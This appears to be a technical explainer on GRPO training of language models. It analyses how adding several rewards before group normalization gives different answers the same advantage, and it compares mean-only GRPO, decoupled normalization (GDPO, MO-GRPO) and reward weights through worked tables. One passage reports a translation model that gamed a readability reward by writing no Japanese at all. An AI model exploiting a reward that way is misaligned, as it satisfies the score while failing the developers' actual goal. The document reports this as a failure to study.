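# How summing several rewards before GRPO normalization hides differences between answers

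## How GRPO trains on several rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or a second model gives each answer a score, called the reward. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) introduced the method to train a model on grade-school and competition mathematics. DeepSeek later applied the same formula to a much larger general-purpose model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

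GRPO takes one reward per answer, but developers often want answers that are correct, follow a format and stay short, and they have a separate reward for each goal. They usually add these rewards up and run GRPO on the total. Answers with different merits can then receive the same training signal, and a reward that varies a lot can outweigh one that varies little.

### One training step

For each prompt, the current model produces G answers, called rollouts, which together form a group. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question. The default is 8 in Hugging Face's open-source implementation, documented in *GRPO Trainer*.

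Each rollout then gets a reward. For math problems, a short program can compare the final answer with the known solution and return 1 or 0. Where no such check exists, a reward model (a network trained on comparisons between answers) scores the answer instead.

GRPO converts the rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage is the number that sets how strongly training makes it more or less likely. The formula subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, or spread:

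Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

GRPO uses the group mean to estimate how well the model should do on this prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method GRPO is based on, gets this estimate from a separate network called the critic. GRPO needs no critic, which saves memory because the critic is usually as large as the model being trained. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models, including the critic, that PPO training on human preferences must hold in memory at once.

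Finally, training updates the model's parameters. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so sound reasoning and a broken answer tag in the same rollout get the same advantage. For each token, the training objective multiplies the advantage by a ratio, which is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability at the time of sampling. Training raises the objective by making tokens more likely in rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely in rollouts with a negative one. Clipping limits these changes. At the usual setting of 0.2, a token in a rollout with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has grown by 20 percent. Shao and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which Hugging Face leaves out by default.

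Suppose that four rollouts answer a mathematics question and only the first is right. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.75. Dividing by G − 1 = 3 gives 0.25, and the spread is the square root of that, 0.5.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

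Training pushes strongly towards the one success and more weakly away from each failure. With two right answers out of four, the advantages would be about 0.87 for the right answers and −0.87 for the wrong ones. If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal.

### Mean-only GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the spread. In the example, the advantages are then the numbers in the third column, 0.75 and −0.25. The name mean-only GRPO covers any version that computes advantages this way, including Dr. GRPO.

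Dropping the spread was meant to remove what the paper calls a question-level difficulty bias. In a group of 64 rollouts with a single right answer, the spread is 0.125, so dividing by it multiplies every distance from the mean by 8. With 32 right answers, the spread is about 0.5 and the factor is only about 2. Questions the model nearly always fails therefore weigh more in the update than questions it solves half the time. So do questions it nearly always solves, since one failure in 64 gives the same spread as one success. Reinforcement learning code often normalizes advantages, but typically over a whole batch, which does not favour some questions over others in this way.

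The accompanying experiment trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving, which did not happen with Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers in particular were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. This is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the spread, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by each answer's length, which directly affects how long answers get.

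Hugging Face warns that without division by the spread, the size of the updates depends directly on the scale of the raw rewards. Xiao, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *BNPO*, defend the division because it makes the estimated update less noisy when rewards vary widely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat the three methods as different ways of handling the spread. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. They prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the spread is exactly the size of the training update. With one reward, the dispute is therefore about how much each question should count, but with several rewards, the spread of the total also depends on how the rewards vary together.

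### Why there are several rewards, and how they were added

Users often need more from an answer than correctness. A program that reads the model's output needs it in a fixed structure, and long answers take more time and money to generate. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that popularized this kind of training, was already trained with separate rewards for accuracy and format.

Tool calling shows the need for several rewards most clearly. The model calls outside programs, such as a search engine or a calculator. It must name the right tool, fill in the right parameters, and write the call so that software can read it. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this with two rewards. The format reward is 1 if all required fields appear in the correct order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and gives partial credit for tool names, parameter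 names and parameter values.

For example, suppose a question's reference solution is one tool call with two parameters. A perfect match is worth 4 points: one for the tool's name, one for the set of parameter names and one for each value. A rollout that gets everything right except one value earns 3 points, which the scoring rule rescales to 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5. If the rollout also follows the required format, its reward profile, the list of its separate rewards, is (format 1, correctness 1.5).

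Qian and colleagues then added the two numbers, which gives 2.5 here and a total between −3 and 4 in general, and ran ordinary GRPO on the totals. This method is summed normalization. For n rewards, the total r₁ + … + rₙ replaces the single reward in the advantage formula. Developers can weight each reward before adding. Even without explicit weights, the chosen ranges act as weights, because correctness can move the total by 6 points and format by 1. Dividing by the spread afterwards does not correct this imbalance, because it rescales the total as a whole.

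The practice worked well enough to spread. Qian and colleagues reported a 17 percent improvement over the base models and 15 percent over models trained only to imitate examples. By January 2026, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) described adding the rewards and applying GRPO directly as the general approach. Hugging Face's software also still does this by default, and its mid-2026 documentation lists normalizing each reward first as an option.

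### Sparse and dense rewards

Some rewards distinguish between the rollouts in a group more often than others. A group is active for a reward if its rollouts don't all receive the same value. A sparse correctness reward is given for a right answer, which few rollouts reach, so many groups contain no success. A dense auxiliary reward is given for format, length or style, and it differs between rollouts in most groups.

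The gap can be large. If each rollout has a 5 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, about a third of groups of eight are active for correctness. If each has a 60 percent chance of passing a format check, 98 percent of groups are active for format. (In much of the reinforcement learning literature, "sparse" refers to time instead, and means a reward that arrives only at the end of a long sequence of actions.)

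Whether the correctness or format reward is sparse depends on the task and the model. In tool calling, partial credit for correctness separates rollouts even when none is perfect, but marking a hard mathematics problem 1 or 0 often does not. On a tool-calling benchmark, Liu and colleagues measured correct format in under 5 percent of answers from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model and in 58 percent from the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. The format reward would be sparse for the smaller model and dense for the larger one. Once a model passes the format check every time, the reward no longer provides any signal.

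### Who noticed the problem, and when

The idea of normalizing each reward separately predates the papers that made it known. In May 2025, Xue, Wu and colleagues adapted GRPO to image and video generation in *DanceGRPO*. Models trained only on a score for visual appeal produced unnatural, "oily" pictures, so the researchers added a second reward model that scores how well the picture fits the text. The two reward models use different scales, so the training algorithm subtracts the mean and divides by the spread for each reward separately before adding the results. This is decoupled normalization, although Xue and colleagues gave it only a short paragraph and presented it as a practical way to handle the difference in scale.

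Xiao and colleagues followed in June 2025 with a method for language models. Their "advantage decomposition" computes an advantage for each right-or-wrong reward and averages them. They contrasted this with earlier methods that add the rewards first, and said that normalizing one reward no longer interferes with the others. They divide by a Beta density instead of the group spread. This density is a curve over success rates whose shape adapts as the model improves. For one fixed shape, the density is proportional to the spread of a right-or-wrong reward, so the method is the same as decoupled normalization up to a constant factor.

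Unlike those two papers, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, September 2025) made the failure of the sum its main subject. It showed mathematically that the summed advantage follows the rewards with high variance and can neglect the rest. In one experiment, a model was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote no Japanese at all, and the readability formula scored this output at 0.99. *MO-GRPO* fixes the problem by normalizing each reward separately before summing, as *DanceGRPO* had done four months earlier.

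In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA described a different fault, in which distinct combinations of rewards receive identical advantages. Their method, GDPO, applies decoupled normalization and then batch-wise normalization, which rescales the combined advantages over all prompts in the training batch. The machine learning conference ICML included *GDPO* in its 2026 programme. The decoupled formula came from the work of spring 2025. The later papers explained what goes wrong without it, and GDPO added the batch-wise step.

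### Conventions for the worked examples

Published implementations differ slightly in how they compute the spread. Qian and colleagues use divisor G and add a small constant to the result to avoid dividing by zero. Liu and colleagues give advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071 for two rollouts with total rewards of 0 and 1, which implies that they use the sample standard deviation, with divisor G − 1. Divisor G would give −1 and 1.

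All worked examples use the sample standard deviation with no stabilizing constant, and give values before batch-wise normalization. A reward that is the same for every rollout in a group contributes zero. Computing the standard deviation with divisor G − 1 instead of G multiplies every normalized advantage in a group of four by 0.87, which changes the size of the advantages but not which of them are equal.

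## How different reward profiles receive the same advantage

Summed normalization loses information both when it adds up each rollout's rewards and when it normalizes the totals within a group. Rollouts in a group that earned different rewards can have the same total, and so receive the same advantage (equal sums). If every rollout in a group has the same total, the group provides no signal, even if the rollouts earned different rewards (constant sums). Dividing by the spread of the totals can also give two groups the same advantages when the gaps between their totals differ in size (rescaled groups).

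Developers can change the summing of rewards and the division by the standard deviation independently, so it matters which step removes which differences between answers. In the Hugging Face trainer code that Liu and colleagues reproduce on their project page, for example, a single setting turns off the division without changing the summing.

### Equal sums

Suppose a task has one pass-or-fail reward for correctness and another for format. A rollout that earns both rewards totals 2, a rollout that earns only one of them totals 1, and a rollout that earns neither totals 0. In a group of four, one answer might be right but badly formatted, two might be wrong but well formatted, and one might earn nothing.

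| Rollout | Total | Advantage, summed normalization | Advantage, mean-only GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Format only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Format only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

Training reinforces two wrong answers as strongly as the one right answer. This happens because the first three rollouts have the same total reward, and every step after the addition uses only the totals. Leaving out the division by the spread therefore does not help. In a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Liu and colleagues give the example of an accurate but verbose answer and a brief but wrong one, which training treats as "equally good".

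How often such ties occur depends on the success rates. In the earlier example, a rollout has a 5 percent chance of a right answer and a 60 percent chance of correct format. If the two are independent, about 15 percent of groups of eight contain both a correct-only and a format-only rollout. That is more than two in five of the groups that contain any right answer.

The number of ties grows with the number of rewards. For n pass-or-fail rewards of equal weight, there are 2ⁿ profiles but only n + 1 totals. Eight rewards give 256 profiles and nine totals, and 70 of the profiles share the total 4. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes the same kind of tie when the reward is the pass rate, the share of automatic checks an answer passes: answers that pass different checks receive the same reward if they pass the same number. Rewarding only answers that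 pass every check creates even more ties, because all partly successful answers then receive the same reward.

Continuous scores do not prevent ties either. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trains models to describe images, with graded rewards for precision, coverage and quality of language. The paper proves that adding the rewards before normalization is a many-to-one mapping from reward profiles to advantages. The proof holds the other rollouts in the group fixed and varies the rewards of one. The group mean and spread then depend on that rollout only through its weighted total, and so does its advantage. Any two profiles with the same weighted total therefore receive the same advantage.

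With two rewards, the profiles that share a total lie on a line. With K rewards, they form a hyperplane of K − 1 dimensions, and the advantage changes only when a profile moves off that hyperplane. The proof covers any choice of weights, because new weights only tilt the hyperplane. Ye and colleagues state the result for groups of at least three and for GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. The same reasoning covers mean-only GRPO, because the group mean also depends on the varied rollout only through its total. Ye and colleagues also show that decoupled normalization generally gives different advantages to profiles with the same total.

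### Rescaled groups

Liu and colleagues give an example with two rollouts. If the rollouts' total rewards are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. Totals of 0 and 2, or of 1 and 2, give the same advantages.

Subtracting the mean already makes the first and last cases alike, since totals of 0 and 1 and totals of 1 and 2 both become −0.5 and 0.5. Comparing rollouts with their group is meant to do this, and every method discussed here does it. Totals of 0 and 2 become −1 and 1, which are twice as large, but their standard deviation is also twice as large (1.4142 instead of 0.7071), so dividing by it removes this difference.

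The cancellation is general. Multiply all totals in a group by a positive number a and add a constant b. The mean μ becomes aμ + b and the spread σ becomes aσ, so the advantage stays the same:

((ar + b) − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (r − μ) / σ

Ichihara and colleagues use this identity to support decoupled normalization. For a single reward, a score out of 100 has the same effect as a score out of 1, so the developer need not worry about units. When several rewards are summed, the size of the gap also reflects how many rewards separate the better rollout from the worse one, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that information too. In groups of four, the totals (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 2) both give three advantages of −0.5 and one of 1.5. In a group of two, the advantages depend only on the order of the totals.

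Even when two groups are not exact rescalings of each other, their top rollouts can receive nearly the same advantage. Ye and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, two of which have fixed reward profiles of (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18), for totals of 1.05 and 1.00. If the third rollout scores (0.9, 0.3), its total is 1.2 and its advantage is 1.12. A perfect score of (1, 1) raises its total to 2 but its advantage only to 1.15, close to the maximum of 1.155 possible in a group of three. Under mean-only GRPO, the advantage would rise from 0.12 to 0.65.

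As with a single reward, dividing by the spread changes how much a prompt counts in the update but preserves the order of its rollouts and their relative distances. Liu and colleagues argue on their project page that, intuitively, totals of 0 and 2 should produce a stronger signal than totals of 0 and 1, because the better rollout has satisfied two rewards instead of one. This follows if the aim is to raise the expected total, since a rollout that is 2 points better contributes twice as much to that aim as one that is 1 point better.

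### Constant sums

Suppose two of four rollouts earn only the correctness reward and the other two earn only the format reward. Each reward varies within the group, but all four totals are 1, so the group gives no more signal than one whose answers are all wrong. A trainer that discards groups with identical totals, as DAPO does, would discard this one.

Summing the rewards is again the cause. Mean-only GRPO also gives these rollouts zero advantage, because subtracting the group mean of 1 from a sum of 1 leaves 0 before any division. With the success rates used above, only about 0.4 percent of groups of eight contain different reward profiles that all have the same sum. This is more common in small groups, and when two rewards compete so that a rollout usually earns one or the other.

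Liu and colleagues support GDPO with a case in which rollouts earn different rewards but the same total, and they write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. Suppose three rollouts have correctness rewards (1, 1, 0) and format rewards (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1. Normalizing each reward separately does give non-zero values, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for correctness and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for format. But GDPO then adds these values under the paper's own formula, so all three rollouts receive an advantage of zero.

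### All ten pairs of profiles

Two pass-or-fail rewards give each rollout one of four possible profiles, so two rollouts can form ten pairs if their order does not matter. The table covers all ten and gives the advantage of the second rollout in each. The first rollout gets the same number with the opposite sign.

| First and second rollout | Totals | Summed normalization | Mean-only GRPO | Decoupled normalization |
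|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format only, format only | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct only, correct only | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, both | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format only, correct only | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither, format only | 0, 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Neither, correct only | 0, 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Format only, both | 1, 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Correct only, both | 1, 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
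| Neither, both | 0, 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |

When rewards are summed before normalization, a pair of rollouts produces either a signal of fixed size or no signal. In four of the five pairs that produce no signal, the two rollouts have identical reward profiles, so there is nothing to learn from comparing them. In the fifth, one answer is wrong but well formatted and the other is right but badly formatted, and both have the same total reward.

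Mean-only GRPO produces three outcomes. It separates the last pair from the four above it, restoring the distinction that rescaling each group removed, but pairs with zero advantage stay at zero. Decoupled normalization sorts the ten pairs into the same three outcomes, with advantages 1.414 times as large. A pass-or-fail reward that differs between two rollouts always has a standard deviation of 0.7071, so dividing each reward by its own standard deviation scales every advantage by the same factor. GDPO's batch-wise step would not change which pairs receive the same advantages.

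Liu and colleagues use this two-rollout setting to introduce GDPO, and report two distinct results for GRPO and three for GDPO. They list six combinations of totals instead of ten pairs of profiles, so three of the pairs appear as a single entry with totals of 1 and 1. This hides the fact that GDPO also gives no signal when a right but badly formatted answer is paired with a well-formatted wrong one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that removing the division by the standard deviation also separates totals of 0 and 2 from totals of 0 and 1, and note that DeepSeek-V3.2 has dropped this division too. They base their case against mean-only GRPO on larger groups and training experiments.

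### Larger groups and more rewards

The two methods behave differently when rewards can have different spreads in the same group. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that, with four rollouts, an active pass-or-fail reward has a spread of 0.50 or 0.58. Decoupled normalization therefore gives slightly more weight to a reward that one rollout in four earns than to a reward that two in four earn, which can break ties that mean-only GRPO leaves in place.

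Liu and colleagues counted how many distinct results each method can produce, first with two rewards as the number of rollouts rose from 2 to 16, then with four rollouts as the number of rewards rose from two to eight. GDPO's count was the highest throughout, and its lead grew in both comparisons. Mean-only GRPO's count was only slightly higher than that of summed normalization. The paper plots the counts as curves without exact figures, on scales that run to 175 for the first comparison and 700 for the second.

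With four rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, there are 35 possible groups of profiles, ignoring order. Summed normalization maps them to 7 different sets of advantages, mean-only GRPO to 10, and decoupled normalization to 14. Decoupling doubles the number of sets that summing produces, but 14 is still less than half of 35. Some of these mergers are harmless. If the two rewards count equally, a group in which one rollout earns only the correctness reward and the rest earn nothing should get the same advantages as a group in which one rollout earns only the format reward and the rest earn nothing.

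A method with a higher count distinguishes more cases, but its signal is not necessarily better, because it may favour the wrong rollout in some of them.

### When equal totals are the stated objective

A developer who adds two rewards with equal weights treats a point for format as worth the same as a point for correctness. By that standard, an answer that earns only the correctness reward is as good as one that earns only the format reward, and the two should receive the same advantage. Olaleye and colleagues argue that if the weights apply to the raw rewards, the objective is the weighted sum of the expected rewards, and adding the rewards before normalizing follows that objective. A method that gives different advantages to two answers with equal totals then optimizes a different objective.

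This objection holds for equal sums and constant sums. If half the rollouts in a group earn only the correctness reward and the other half earn only the format reward, making one half more likely at the expense of the other doesn't change the expected total, so a zero signal is correct for the developer's objective. The objection doesn't hold for rescaled groups. Summed normalization ranks the rollouts in a group as the objective does, but dividing by the group's spread gives prompts different weights that aren't part of the objective. Mean-only GRPO, which skips this division, weights the prompts as the objective does.

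With a weight of 2 for correctness and 1 for format, the four profiles total 3, 2, 1 and 0, so no two tie. In the group of four from the first table, the right answer now receives an advantage of 1.22, the two well-formatted wrong answers receive 0, and the last rollout receives −1.22. The group whose equal totals had given every rollout an advantage of 0 now gives 0.87 to its right answers and −0.87 to its wrong ones. Normalization can still hide how far apart the totals are. With two rollouts, every pair of different profiles still gives −0.71 and 0.71, whether the totals differ by 1, 2 or 3.

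The number of distinct results also depends on the reward weights. For four rollouts, changing from equal weights to weights of 2 and 1 raises the number under summed normalization from 7 to 14, the same number as decoupled normalization (GDPO) gives with equal weights. With weights of 2 and 1, mean-only GRPO gives 20 and GDPO gives 23. Much of GDPO's lead in these counts therefore depends on using equal weights.

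Weights are an imperfect remedy. Ye and colleagues prove that they cannot remove ties between continuous rewards. Even with pass-or-fail rewards, sensible-looking weights can leave ties. Olaleye and colleagues use weights of 1.0 for accuracy, 0.5 for format, 0.3 for length and 0.2 for structure. The last three add up to 1.0, so in a plain sum of pass-or-fail rewards, a right answer that fails everything else would tie with a wrong answer that passes everything else. Their experiments avoid this by giving the three smaller rewards only when accuracy is positive. Weights can also break a tie in favor of the wrong answer. Weights of 1 for correctness and 2 for format separate all four profiles, but they rank the well-formatted wrong answer above the badly formatted right one. More generally, Ichihara and colleagues prove that rescaling the individual rewards can reverse the order of two rollouts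 in the sum.

The main reply to the objection is that developers seldom intend the priorities that their weights imply. Liu and colleagues assume equal importance in their analysis but acknowledge that this does not always hold in practice. Ye and colleagues set their weights to 0.1 for precision and 0.3 each for coverage and language because this gave better results. That is a reason to use those weights, but it hardly shows that they consider precision a third as important as coverage or language.

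Such a tie can arise unintentionally with the tool-calling rewards of Qian and colleagues. Their correctness reward has the same range for every question, so each parameter value is worth less when the call has more parameters. In the earlier example with two parameters, a perfect call in the wrong format would score 3, and the well-formatted call with one wrong value would score 2.5. With four parameters, a value is worth exactly 1 point, the same as the format reward, and both calls score 3. With six parameters, the call with the wrong value scores higher, 3.25 to 3. A developer is unlikely to want the importance of format to depend on the number of parameters.

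## Normalizing each reward separately before adding

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalizes each reward separately across the rollouts in a group and then adds the results, whereas summed normalization adds the rewards first. Sampling, clipping and the model update stay the same as in GRPO, so Liu and colleagues present GDPO as a drop-in replacement that needs only minor code changes.

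### The calculation

Let rᵢₖ be the value of reward k for rollout i, and let μₖ and σₖ be the mean and spread of that reward in the group. GDPO first normalizes each reward:

zᵢₖ = (rᵢₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

It then multiplies each normalized reward by a weight wₖ, which the developer sets, and adds the products:

Aᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … (one term for each reward)

The last step is batch-wise normalization. It uses the mean m and the standard deviation s of the combined advantages of all rollouts in the training batch, across all prompts:

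final advantage = (Aᵢ − m) / s

In pseudocode:

```
for each group in the batch:
    for each reward k:
        z[k] = (r[k] - mean(r[k])) / (std(r[k]) + eps)
    A = w[1]*z[1] + w[2]*z[2] + ...
```

m, s = mean and std of A over the whole batch
advantage = (A - m) / (s + eps)
```

The small constant eps prevents division by zero, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.0001. Their code also replaces missing rewards with 0. If a reward doesn't apply to a prompt, every rollout in the group gets 0 and the reward adds nothing to the sum. If it is missing for only some rollouts, the code treats those rollouts as having scored 0, which is in the middle of a scale from −3 to 3.

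The table below shows the calculation for a batch of two prompts, with four rollouts each and equally weighted rewards. The first group comes from the start of the previous section, where normalizing the summed reward gave the right answer and the two well-formatted wrong answers the same advantage of 0.5.

| Prompt and rollout | Correctness, normalized | Format, normalized | Sum | Final advantage |
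|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: correct only | 1.5 | −0.87 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 1: format only (two rollouts) | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 1: neither | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1.37 | −0.95 |
| 2: both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.08 |
| 2: neither (three rollouts) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.69 |

The right answer to the first prompt now gets a larger advantage than the two wrong ones. The best answer to the second prompt earned both rewards, and its advantage is much larger still. Normalizing the summed rewards would have given it an advantage of 1.5, the same as if it had earned only one.

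MO-GRPO, by Ichihara and colleagues, also normalizes each reward separately before adding them, but it has no weights or batch step, so the "Sum" column contains its advantages for these two groups.

### Why the order makes a difference

Normalization consists of a subtraction and a division, and only the division makes the order matter. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. A program can therefore subtract each reward's mean and then add, or add first and then subtract the mean of the totals, and get the same numbers. Write dᵢₖ for the distance rᵢₖ − μₖ of a reward from its group mean. For two rewards, the three methods (leaving out the batch step) are then:

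| Method | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Mean-only GRPO | w₁dᵢ₁ + w₂dᵢ₂ |
| Summed normalization | (w₁dᵢ₁ + w₂dᵢ₂) / σ, where σ is the spread of the weighted total |
| Decoupled normalization | (w₁/σ₁)dᵢ₁ + (w₂/σ₂)dᵢ₂ |

Summed normalization divides both rewards by the same number, so they keep the relative weights the developer chose, w₁ and w₂. Decoupled normalization divides each reward by its own standard deviation, σ₁ or σ₂. This is equivalent to mean-only GRPO with weights of w₁/σ₁ and w₂/σ₂, recalculated for every group.

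In verl, an open-source training library with a built-in version of GDPO, the function that computes the advantages has an option to skip division by the spread, as in Dr. GRPO. Without that division, the function still handles each reward separately, but because of the identity, the result is the same as subtracting the group mean from the weighted total. The batch step is then the only difference from mean-only GRPO.

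It also explains why MO-GRPO prevents a high-variance reward from dominating. Ichihara and colleagues measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. In very large groups with uncorrelated rewards, this correlation is σₖ/σ if the rewards are summed before normalization, where σₖ is the reward's standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, as in their simulation, the formula gives 0.20 and 0.98. If each reward is normalized separately, the correlation is 1/√K for each of K rewards, or 0.71 for two.

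The rewards influence the sum less equally when some of them overlap. Suppose a developer uses one correctness reward and two length rewards that always agree but are unrelated to correctness. The general formula of Ichihara and colleagues then gives a correlation with the sum of 0.89 for each length reward and 0.45 for correctness. Normalizing each reward separately equalizes their spreads, but length still counts twice because it appears twice in the sum.

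Decoupled normalization also removes any priority that developers expressed through a reward's range. For example, Qian and colleagues gave correctness a wider range in their tool-calling rewards, but dividing by the spread cancels the effect of that range. A developer who wants correctness to count for more has to give it a larger weight after normalization.

### Which ties decoupling breaks

In a group where both rewards are active and have equal weights, the advantage of a correct-only rollout exceeds that of a format-only rollout by

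1/σ_correct − 1/σ_format

for pass-or-fail rewards. The tie therefore breaks only if the spreads differ. If c of the G rollouts earn a pass-or-fail reward, its spread is

√(c(G − c) / (G(G − 1)))

This value is the same for c and G − c, so two rewards have equal spreads when the same number of rollouts earn each, or when the number that earn one equals the number that miss the other. In a group of four, the tie breaks only if two rollouts earn one reward and one or three earn the other.

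The formula also limits how far decoupling can shift the balance between two active pass-or-fail rewards. For even G, the largest possible ratio of their spreads is G/(2√(G − 1)). One reward can therefore count at most 15 percent more than the other in a group of four, and about twice as much in a group of 16.

This favors whichever reward has the smaller spread. In the first group of the worked example, that was correctness, because one rollout was correct and two were well formatted. If two rollouts instead earn only the correctness reward, one earns only the format reward and one earns nothing, the advantages swap, so the right answers get 0.37 each and the well-formatted wrong answer gets 0.63. A fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards would rank the two kinds of answer the same way in both groups. Decoupled normalization breaks such ties according to how the rest of the group scored, and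 it reflects the developer's view of which reward matters more only if the weights express it.

With graded rewards, the ratio of the spreads has no such limit, and decoupling can create ties of its own. This happens, for example, when one of four rollouts is right and a style model scores the answers 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, with the highest score going to a wrong answer.

| Rollout | Correctness | Style | Summed normalization | Decoupled normalization |
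|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.51 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.51 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 1 |

When the rewards are summed before normalization, the 0.01 difference in style hardly matters. Decoupled normalization multiplies style differences by 200 and correctness differences by 2, so the fourth answer receives the same advantage as the right one. A stabilizing constant of 0.0001 barely changes this, because the spread of the style scores is 0.005. If the style difference is only noise in the style model, training reinforces that noise as strongly as the right answer.

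### What stays merged

Decoupled normalization gives the same advantages to a group in which every rollout earned a particular reward as to an otherwise identical group in which none did. With two rollouts, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 1 and 2, because decoupled normalization subtracts the group mean, as the other methods do.

Normalizing each reward separately also still hides the size of a gap within a single reward. Correctness scores of (0, 0, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0, 0, 1) both become (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5). Decoupled normalization therefore keeps the difficulty bias that the Dr. GRPO paper criticized, but applies it to each reward separately.

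### Rewards that cancel

The most serious loss occurs when two equally weighted rewards have a constant total. If every total in the group is c, the second reward is c minus the first. Its mean is then c − μ₁, and its spread is the same as that of the first reward, since reversing a set of numbers and shifting them does not change how far apart they are. Hence:

zᵢ₂ = ((c − rᵢ₁) − (c − μ₁)) / σ₁ = −(rᵢ₁ − μ₁) / σ₁ = −zᵢ₁

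The two normalized rewards are exact opposites, so they sum to zero for every rollout. The batch step cannot restore the differences between rollouts, because it gives the same value to rollouts with equal sums.

This result explains the previous section's error in the January 2026 text of *GDPO*. The rewards (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) add up to 1 for every rollout, so the advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues' abstract and plain-language summary for the ICML 2026 version repeat the general claim that GDPO preserves the differences between answers, but neither mentions this exception or corrects the example.

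Unequal weights prevent the cancellation. The sum becomes (w₁ − w₂)zᵢ₁, which favours the reward with the larger weight. With weights of 2 for correctness and 1 for format, the two right answers in the example would each get 0.58 and the well-formatted wrong answer would get −1.15, before the batch step.

Graded rewards cancel whenever one falls linearly as the other rises, that is, when r₂ = c − a·r₁ for some positive a, even if their total varies. Dividing each reward by its spread removes the factor a, so the two normalized rewards are opposites and sum to zero. Normalizing the summed reward would have kept a signal in these groups unless a = 1.

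The tool-calling rewards provide an extreme case. Suppose two of four rollouts make a perfect call in the wrong format, and the other two follow the format but get the call entirely wrong. Their correctness rewards are (3, 3, −3, −3), their format rewards are (0, 0, 1, 1), and their totals are (3, 3, −2, −2). Summed normalization gives the perfect calls an advantage of 0.87 and the wrong ones −0.87. Decoupled normalization with equal weights gives all four zero. In a group of two, it gives both rollouts zero whenever one is better on the first reward and the other is better on the second, regardless of the size of either gap.

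Two equally weighted rewards cancel exactly only if they are perfectly negatively correlated, but a strong negative correlation also weakens the signal. If their correlation is ρ, the spread of the summed advantages within a group is √(2 + 2ρ). This is 2 if the rewards agree completely, 1.41 if they are uncorrelated, and 0.45 at a correlation of −0.9. The two rewards still have equal influence by Ichihara and colleagues' definition, but at −0.9 each has a correlation of only 0.22 with the advantage. This affects competing goals, such as accuracy and brevity when short answers are usually wrong.

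### Three rewards with a constant total

With three or more rewards, a group can have a constant total and still produce a signal. In this example, two rollouts earn the first reward, one earns the second and one earns the third:

| Rollout | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Total | Sum of normalized rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.134 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.134 |
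| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.134 |

Summed normalization and mean-only GRPO give all four rollouts an advantage of zero. Under decoupled normalization, the first reward has a spread of 0.58 and the other two have a spread of 0.5, so earning the second or third reward counts for slightly more than earning the first. The third rollout's normalized rewards are −0.866, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0.134.

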